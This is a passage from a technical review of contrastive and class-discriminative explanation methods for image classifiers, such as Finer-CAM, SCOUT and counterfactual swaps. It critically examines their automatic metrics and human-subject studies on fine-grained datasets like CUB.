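$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d, \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d}\sum_k \alpha_k^{c,d} A^k\Big)$$

The strength $\gamma$ is the share $s$ from the example. The method needs no photograph of the rival class, only its score.

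The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. In the two-feature network, the hard top contributes −1 to "convertible", which the ReLU would turn into 0, so subtracting the finished maps would give the hard top 2 points instead of 3. The examples in *Finer-CAM* also show that subtracting finished maps leaves a lot of noise.

By default, Finer-CAM uses a strength of 0.6 and three similar classes, apparently those that the network ranks just below the target for the image. At that strength, the quantity of interest is a mixture:

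$$S_c - 0.6\,S_d = 0.4\,S_c + 0.6\,(S_c - S_d)$$

So the default map is partly an ordinary Grad-CAM map. In the two-feature network, its weights are 1.2 for the wheels and 2.6 for the hard top. If every class's wheel weight rose by 10, the map's wheel weight would rise to 5.2, above the hard top's, even though no decision had changed. A viewer who sees a faintly highlighted wheel can't tell whether the wheel helps separate the classes or the highlight is left over from the incomplete subtraction.

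The experiments cover five fine-grained datasets: two of birds, one of cars, one of aircraft and one of fish. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each dataset on top of a frozen CLIP network. Besides the usual deletion test, they use a measure called relative drop. With $p^c$ and $p^d$ as the probabilities of the target and the most similar class, and a star for the values after deleting the most highlighted pixels,

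$$\mathrm{RD} = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

This is how much the deletion narrows the gap between the two classes. In each cell below, the first number is for Grad-CAM and the second is for Finer-CAM built on Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop, 5% of pixels deleted (higher is better) | Share of the map inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079, 0.076 | 0.174, 0.192 | – |
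| CUB | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.101, 0.112 | 0.582, 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.055, 0.060 | 0.561, 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.039, 0.039 | 0.097, 0.113 | 0.608, 0.614 |
| FishVista | 0.037, 0.039 | 0.177, 0.193 | – |

Relative drop improved on every dataset, but by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of class activation map and a second frozen network, DINOv2, and relative drop at 5% rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Scores on the deletion test barely changed. They consider that test unsuitable because it tracks only the target's probability, and they are right that a map of the difference need not do well on it. But a map that omitted the wheels should do worse, so the nearly unchanged scores may mean that the two kinds of map are still much alike.

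Relative drop also favours Finer-CAM by design, because it measures nearly the same difference that the method explains. On Birds-525, comparing with only the second-ranked class gave a relative drop of 0.198, and Zhang and colleagues describe this comparison as directly optimising the measure. Comparing with the third-ranked class gave 0.178, and with the fourth-ranked class 0.174. Plain Grad-CAM also scored 0.174, so most of the gain seems to depend on using the same comparison class in the map and the test. A high score is still not guaranteed, because the map comes from a gradient on the intact image, while the test deletes pixels and runs the network again.

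The box measure can't show whether a map highlights the wing, because the box surrounds the whole bird. The classifiers were also fairly weak on four of the five datasets, with accuracies between 53.9% and 64.9%, compared with 95.3% on Birds-525. Zhang and colleagues note that Finer-CAM often fails when the classifier is wrong.

### All rivals at once

Subtracting one rival ignores the others, and subtracting the average of all of them has the opposite problem. With 200 bird species, nearly all of the 199 rivals are irrelevant to a given photograph, so their average hardly changes the map. Wang and Wang weight each rival by its probability instead. If $\phi^t$ is any gradient-based map for the target class $t$, the contrastive map is

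$$\phi^t_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad\qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. With only two classes, the rival's weight is 1 and the formula is the full subtraction. With more, nobody has to compute a map for each class, because the same combination appears in the gradient of the softmax probability:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big)$$

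The contrastive map is therefore the ordinary map of the probability, up to a constant. Switching from the logit to the probability changes what the map shows, from what supports a class to what supports that class over the others. Wang and Wang complain that the two are often mixed up by researchers and in software packages.

For one CUB photograph, the network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Blurring all the regions that the ordinary Grad-CAM map marked as evidence against the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability, but lowered it to 0.013. Blurring the regions chosen with the contrastive map instead raised it to 0.835.

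Wang and Wang repeated this kind of test on five fine-grained datasets, using images whose runner-up had a probability above 0.1. They left visible only the areas that a map counted for a class, or only those it counted against it, and measured how the top two classes shared the probability between them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, ran the test again on CUB with their own code. These are the shares with Grad-CAM and blurring:

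| Areas left visible | Share on the intact image | Ordinary map | Contrastive map | Ordinary map, reproduced | Contrastive map, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the top class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Against the top class | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| For the runner-up | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the runner-up | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

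The last row shows the clearest failure of ordinary maps. When only the areas that supposedly counted against the runner-up remained, its share rose from 0.290 to 0.418. The reproduction found the same pattern after blurring equal areas for both kinds of map, so a difference in area does not explain the advantage over ordinary maps.

Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed the results of an ImageNet experiment that made tiny changes to the pixels, following the sign of each map. Changes based on the contrastive map raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while changes based on the ordinary map mainly raised the logit. To reproduce these results, they had to correct an equation and triple the published limit on the pixel changes. They consider both results unsurprising, because a method that explains the probability should do well when the probability is the measure. The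 same objection applies to relative drop.

The reproduction could not match the original paper's heatmaps. Its maps had much larger negative areas, presumably because the original paper did not describe how the maps were drawn. This mismatch matters because users judge an explanation by its heatmap, not by a blurring score. On a vision transformer, most of the contrastive Grad-CAM maps made no sense, although a method that follows the network's attention worked better.

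The reproduction also includes the images that Wang and Wang left out because the runner-up was below 0.1. The top class then had an average share of 0.985. Keeping the areas in its favour gave 0.979 with the contrastive map and 0.981 with the ordinary one, so contrast made no real difference for those areas. It still helped somewhat with the areas against the class (0.351 compared with 0.442).

### Bird parts as an answer key

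These tests all use the network's own output to decide whether an explanation is right. CUB's labels for body parts and their attributes offer another standard.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain a classification by finding what would change it. They take one photograph of the predicted class and one of a rival class, and divide each photograph's last feature maps in a VGG-16 network into a 7 by 7 grid. They try all 2,401 ways to replace one cell from the first photograph with one from the second, and keep the swap that most raises the probability of the rival class. They repeat this until the prediction changes, which took an average of 7.4 swaps when the rival class was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a species with similar attributes.

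Goyal and colleagues found that the swapped regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. The regions were near a marked part of the bird in 75% of cases in the first photograph and 80% in the second, but near the same part in both in only 20% of cases. In one example, the method swapped one bird's head for another bird's long legs. A region counts as correct if it is near any marked part, whether or not the two species differ there, so the test can't show that the method found a difference.

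The test with a known answer used artificial images divided into nine cells, with a circle, square or triangle in one of them. The method found the right cell every time, but so would any method that could locate the only shape in the image.

In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) use a second network, trained without labels, to estimate whether two cells show the same part, and favour swaps between cells that do. They also search several photographs of the rival class instead of one. They report explanations that are 27% more consistent in matching parts. They, too, use closeness to a marked part as a stand-in for finding a class difference. Each swap still affects the classifier, but it may no longer be the swap with the largest effect, because the second network also influences the choice.

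Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, compare the attributes themselves. Their explanation multiplies three maps:

$$\text{map for the class} \times (\text{maximum of the rival's map} - \text{rival's map}) \times \text{map of the network's confidence}$$

In the invented network with four car parts, the wheels, bodywork, roof and track contribute 5, 4, 3 and 0 points to "sports car" and 5, 5, 1 and 0 to "convertible". Subtracting the convertible scores from 5 gives the middle factor, which is 0, 0, 4 and 5. Multiplying this by the sports car scores gives 0, 0, 12 and 0, so only the roof remains. The confidence map narrows the result further when the other two maps are blurry. To complete the explanation, Wang and Vasconcelos make a second map on a photograph of the rival class, with the two classes reversed.

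The difference in labelled attributes is calculated for each body part in every pair of species. A part counts as correct for a pair if its difference is among the largest 80% across all pairs and parts. Precision is the share of parts in the highlighted region that are correct.

| Network and rival class | Goyal and colleagues | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random rival | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| VGG16, similar rival | 0.56 | 0.64 |
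| ResNet-50, random rival | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, similar rival | 0.57 | 0.60 |

SCOUT did better throughout and was 50 to over 1,000 times faster. But the comparison includes no random baseline. If 80% of the combinations are correct, a body part picked at random for a random pair of species would be right about 80% of the time. By that rough standard, 0.84 is barely better than chance and 0.76 is slightly worse. Chance is presumably lower for similar species, since fewer of their parts differ, so those rows may be better evidence than they look.

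*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents a newer method whose main scores don't use annotated parts. It explains a misclassified image by swapping in features from 20 correctly classified images until the network gives the correct label. Each step replaces the feature at the position that contributes most to the prediction with a similar one that raises the score for the correct class. One map then shows what supported the wrong class, and another shows what supports the correct one. When the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner (*Geococcyx*), the first map marked the head and the second marked the area around the feet.

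Zhang, Yin and Lee report an insertion score of 43.02 on CUB with ResNet-50, compared with 33.78 for SCOUT, and a deletion score of 10.27 (9.27 in another table of the paper), compared with 13.01. Both tests track the score of one class, so they don't measure whether a region separates two classes. A third measure, the compact activation score, divides the strength of the highlighted features by the area they cover. Halving the area without losing strength doubles the score, so the measure favors small regions whether or not they contain a difference between the species.

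### The expert's difference and the network's

Attribute labels, like other human annotations, record what a person would use to tell classes apart, rather than what the network uses. In *SCOUT*'s labels, the Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, and the sooty albatross has a black throat and a black bill. If a network distinguished the two by the sea behind them, a map that faithfully highlighted the sea would have a precision of zero.

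Wang and Vasconcelos criticise the method of Goyal and colleagues for sometimes highlighting "irrelevant cues, such as the background". But the method chose swaps that changed the network's output, so the background may well have affected that output, even if an ornithologist would ignore it. In one photograph, Eriksson and colleagues found that the contrastive map for the top class put much of its weight on a few spots of background.

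The model that Heidemann and colleagues trained on CUB could predict a bill's attributes even with the bill edited out, so a faithful explanation of those predictions should not point to the bill.

Agreement with annotations is also weak evidence because species usually differ in many parts, and the network may need only one. If the network used the bill, a map that highlighted the throat would still match the annotations, even though it misidentified what the network used. A faithful map that highlighted only the bill would look incomplete because it would miss the other annotated differences.

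Annotations are better used to assess the network, after other tests have established that the map is faithful. If removing the bill narrows the gap between the two logits and removing the throat doesn't, the network relies on the bill, and the attribute labels can then show whether an expert would approve. Zhang and colleagues do something similar when they compare Finer-CAM maps with maps of the attributes that differ most between two CUB species. In one example, the classifier apparently relied mainly on the crest, one of three such attributes. They say a mismatch would mean a faulty classifier or an unlabelled trait, but it could also mean a faulty map.

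### The rival decides the answer

Goyal and colleagues measured how often the most important cell in a photograph stayed the same when they changed the comparison. It stayed the same 78% of the time with different photographs of the same comparison species, and 42% of the time with different comparison species. Since there are 49 cells, 42% is still far above chance, so some regions matter in many comparisons. But which cell is most important depends much more on the comparison species than on the photograph used to represent it.

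In an example from Finer-CAM, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, but these parts are also yellow in the three most similar classes. When Finer-CAM compared the siskin with those classes one at a time, it highlighted the wing in one map, the head in another and the back in the third. All three maps can be correct, because each shows what separates the siskin from a different class.

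Researchers have chosen the rival class in several ways, and none suits every purpose. Vandenhende and colleagues use the species that the network most often confuses with the predicted one. This is sensible for the class as a whole, but a different species may be the closest competitor in a particular photograph. *SCOUT* simulates an experienced user by taking the prediction of a smaller network, AlexNet, as the rival. This produces plausible mistakes, but they come from AlexNet rather than the network under study.

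Weighting all rivals by probability avoids having to choose among them, but it can hide what a user wants to know. Suppose "sports car" has a probability of 0.98, "convertible" has 0.01 and ten other classes have 0.001 each. Wang and Wang's formula gives "convertible" a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. If "convertible" instead had a probability of 0.002 and eighteen other classes had 0.001 each, its weight would be only 0.1. The roof could then nearly disappear from the map, although it still separates sports cars from convertibles just as well.

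When a network misclassifies an image, the obvious comparison is with the correct class, because the user wants to know why the network chose the wrong one instead. In other cases the user has to name the comparison class, as a doctor does when asking why a lesion is type A and not type B. The explanation should then state which class it used. Otherwise, someone who sees only the highlighted wing might conclude that the wing identifies an Andean siskin, when it only separates the siskin from one other bird.

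## Whether people can tell classes apart with the help of an explanation

An explanation can contain the right information in a form that people can't use. In the invented network for sports cars, the correct maps for "sports car" and "convertible" differ by no more than two points for any part. A reader who added up the numbers would find that "sports car" scores higher, but the two maps would look almost the same as coloured heatmaps. An explanation can also persuade people that the network is right when it is wrong. Comparing the explanation with the network doesn't reveal either problem, so some researchers show explanations to people and measure what people can do with them.

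### Naming the object in a map

Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on photographs of everyday scenes, each containing exactly two kinds of labelled object. Online workers saw a map for one of the two objects and said which one it showed. The 43 workers judged four kinds of map for each of 90 combinations of photograph and class, and each map received nine ratings.

The workers named the right object 61.23% of the time with Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvolution and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, and so would maps that ignore the class, because a worker who names the same object for both maps of an image is right once. The 44.44% therefore fits the later finding that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class, since with 90 combinations chance could explain a gap of a few points. Workers did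 worse with guided backpropagation than with deconvolution, even though Selvaraju and colleagues remark that guided backpropagation looks better.

In a separate study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 1.27 with the Grad-CAM combination and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps help people trust the better network. But workers clearly preferred VGG-16 even with guided backpropagation, whose maps people couldn't reliably match to a class. Most of that preference may therefore come from something other than class information, such as cleaner-looking maps.

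Votes on which map people prefer are even weaker evidence, because a program that outlined the object without using the network could win them. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presents a modification of Grad-CAM, 13 people compared the two methods' maps on 250 ImageNet photographs. They knew the class and chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 to Grad-CAM's 56.08, with the rest tied, and the paper takes this as evidence of greater trust in the network.

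### Four explanations for one photograph

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) introduces a harder test, the distinction task. Participants see one photograph with four explanations, each for a different candidate class, and choose the class they think is correct. For some methods, they also choose the class they think the network predicted. The candidates are the network's highest-ranked classes, plus the correct one if it isn't among them. The class names are hidden, so participants can't simply recognise a pelican and pick "pelican".

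The study tests Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on CUB's bird species. It also tests Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, on ImageNet. ProtoTree classifies an image by checking it for one training patch after another, and each result determines which patch comes next. Each combination of method and task had 50 participants, for a total of 950 in 19 studies. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

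| Dataset and method | Found the correct class, network right | Found the correct class, network wrong | Found the network's prediction, network right | Found the network's prediction, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| CUB, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 33.8% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
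| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the network is wrong, a faithful explanation should make the wrong answer look well supported, so people may fail to find the correct class even when the explanation is good. A fairer test is whether they can identify the network's prediction. With Grad-CAM on CUB, they did so in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong, more than twice the rate of guessing, so the maps conveyed some information about its prediction.

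This is still limited evidence of class distinction. Without class names, participants can't check whether a highlighted crest belongs to the species in question. They may have just picked the map that focused most neatly on the bird, without learning what separates one species from another.

In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on CUB, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Across all methods and both datasets, they believed between 53.6% and 67.2% of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general willingness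 to trust the computer.

### Accepting or rejecting the network's answer

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the missing comparison. Participants saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. A control group saw a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network's activations.

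The main study had 320 participants without special training, each working on either ImageNet photographs or its 120 dog breeds. These are their average accuracies:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and map of the prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
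| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps of the network's decision were not statistically significantly better than the map that ignored the network. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with confidence alone.

A third of the photographs were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third had small changes calculated to fool the network. About two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so a greater tendency to accept labels lowers accuracy. Participants with explanations tended to accept the label more often, except for those who saw the map of the prominent object. On the altered dog photographs, every kind of explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong label than confidence alone did. This is more direct evidence of persuasion than the HIVE result.

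Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. On ImageNet, the network alone, using a cut-off on its confidence, made the right decision 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heatmap beat the network alone by 6 to 8 points. The map of the prominent object gave a similar benefit, so the improvement doesn't depend on information about the network. On dogs, only the people shown similar images did better than the network alone (82.88% against 81.14%).

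Similar images help because people can compare them with the photograph. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the lorikeets in the three similar images had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. That difference is a good reason to reject the label, but it doesn't explain why the network chose it. The study measures how well people and the network classify images together, and an explanation can improve their joint performance without isolating any feature the network relies on.

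In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar images averaged 76.67% and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. Expertise did not obviously make the heatmaps more useful, though the groups are too small to conclude much.

### Learning to predict the network

If people understand how a network decides, they should be able to predict its answer on a new photograph. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based a test on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants study five photographs with the network's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on seven new photographs without explanations. Because explanations can't give away the answers on the new photographs, participants need to have learned a rule that carries over to other images to predict well. The test is therefore relevant to concept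 generality as well as class distinction.

The utility score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no explanations, averaged over the three rounds. If people get 60% right without explanations and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25. One control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the network.

The study had 1,150 participants and three pairs of classes, each with its own network. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third was an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The networks had misclassified half of the fox and dog photographs shown, so people couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

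| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the relevant region is large enough for a coarse map to show. In a similar practical case from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps of a network that distinguished doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles, and most doctors in the training pictures were men. Adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on new pictures from 82% to 90%.

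For the fox images, people predicted the network's answer about 60% of the time without explanations, and no attribution method significantly improved on that. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show where to look but not what to look for. A viewer who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether the network responds to its width or its pointed tip. The researchers also found that methods were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike.

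That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on only three pairs of classes, and the foxes differ from the other pairs in more than appearance. The rule for wolves can be stated in a word or two, while the ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

### Do concepts help where heatmaps fail?

Concept explanations are supposed to show what matters as well as where it is. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them with the same protocol on 465 people. Its method ranks the units before the last layer by their contribution to the predicted class and keeps just enough of the top units to reproduce the prediction. To show what a unit responds to, it blurs parts of the photograph until the unit's activation falls below a threshold, then highlights the part whose blurring caused the drop.

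| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the network | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

People told huskies from wolves significantly better with VisionLogic than in any other condition. For otters and beavers, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but Geng and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over no explanation. None of the explanations helped people tell the foxes apart.

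The fox result is less informative than it looks. Without explanations, people in this study already predicted the network's answer 86% of the time on average, so even perfect predictions with explanations would have given a utility of only 1.17. People in the study by Colin and colleagues averaged 60% without explanations, so the task here was evidently much easier, perhaps because more of the network's answers were correct.

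The way the method adds parts may also limit how much it helps people tell similar classes apart. In the invented sports car network, it would start with the wheels, which leave the two classes tied, then add the bodywork, which puts "convertible" ahead, and finally add the roof. The viewer would see all three parts, although the roof alone is enough to put "sports car" ahead.

CRAFT scored poorly in the newer study, although *CRAFT* (2022) had reported from its own human tests, also with three scenarios, that its concepts were useful. Such results may therefore not carry over from one study to another. Each group in the newer study had only about 30 people. Geng and colleagues also point out that accuracy can't exceed 100%, which skews the data, and that the standard statistical tests in earlier studies assume the data isn't skewed. They used tests without that assumption.

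### Do automatic scores predict what helps people?

The three larger studies from 2021 compared their human results with automatic scores and found little connection. In HIVE, measures of how well a Grad-CAM map locates the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between three such measures and human accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Colin and colleagues used the deletion test and found that more faithful maps were, if anything, slightly less useful.

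These results should worry anyone who chooses an explanation method by its score on a popular benchmark, but they don't cover every kind of automatic test. The location measures in HIVE and the study by Nguyen and colleagues compare maps with boxes that people drew around objects, so they measure plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues also computed their correlations only on photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the right response was always to accept the classification. A low correlation there means that a well-placed map doesn't make people much more likely to accept it. The deletion test has a different problem, because it gives the network damaged images that are unfamiliar to it. None of the three studies tested a network prepared for missing patches, or a measure of the difference between two classes.

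An explanation's faithfulness and its usefulness are likely to differ somewhat. For example, a complete list of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help people tell classes apart.

### Opinions and artificial judges

Many recent studies still ask people for their opinion. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), 75% of participants found written summaries of a network's concepts helpful for understanding a prediction. The volunteers in the study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues rated how interpretable concepts were. High ratings are weak evidence that people understand the network, since participants in HIVE believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

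*ConEx* (2026) gave 58 participants a task with a right answer. They saw a photograph with one highlighted concept and chose the matching concept from five candidates of the same class, each illustrated with example images. Because all the candidates belong to one class, people can't succeed by recognising the class. But the task tests whether people can recognise a concept, not whether the network uses it to choose between classes. Participants also described each concept in a word or two, so the researchers could measure how much the descriptions agreed.

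Other researchers replace the people with language models, which are cheaper. *CBX-Bench* (2026) uses several language models that accept images to score explanations of concept bottleneck models. It combines the scores using a method chosen by comparing them with human preferences in 900 pairs of explanations. The combined score is therefore designed to match human preferences, and people may prefer a convincing explanation to a faithful one.

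A model's scores also seem to agree less with those of human annotators on class distinction. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compared the two sets of scores on 192 explanations, using a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Average agreement was between 0.77 and 0.81 on the four image datasets, but only 0.64 on whether an explanation separates the class from others.

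Researchers can also test whether a language model can predict a classifier's answers. *ConSim* (2025) does this for text classifiers, and presents it as a large-scale approximation that doesn't replace studies with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can bypass the explanations by classifying the text itself, which will often give the same answer as the classifier. In one of the paper's tests, the model must reproduce the classifier's output even if it would classify the text differently. Colin and colleagues guarded against the same problem in people by including many misclassified photographs.

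### Is the explanation wrong, or just hard to read?

BagNet's heatmaps contain enough information to identify its prediction, but people often miss it. The network predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so a program could find the prediction from the four maps without error. In HIVE, people found it 50.4% of the time on CUB when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Printing the totals would reveal the prediction but not the reason for it. A map of the difference between two classes might show both. In such a map for the sports car, only the roof would count in favour of the prediction.

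With ProtoTree, the problem seems to be the explanation itself. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so they understood how a decision tree works. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked correlated only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. A clearer layout won't help if the network matches patches that look different to people.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate when researchers simplify an explanation for the test. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten patches with heatmaps, scores and weights, but Kim, Meister and colleagues left out most of this detail. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and groups the patches by class, unlike the network's own procedure. Colin and colleagues argue that complexity is part of what a test should measure,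 so simplifying some methods and not others makes the comparison unfair. After such changes, a good or bad result may be due to the researchers' edits rather than to the original explanation.

The failure on the foxes remains ambiguous for a different reason. The maps may have been unfaithful, or faithful but uninformative about shape, or the network's behaviour may have been too irregular to learn. Testing a group that read a correct description of the network's rule in plain words would help distinguish these cases. If that group also failed to predict the network's answers, better maps would be unlikely to help. Such a description is easy to write for huskies and wolves, because the researchers built the bias into the training pictures, but for kit foxes and red foxes somebody would first have to find out what the ResNet-50 relies on.
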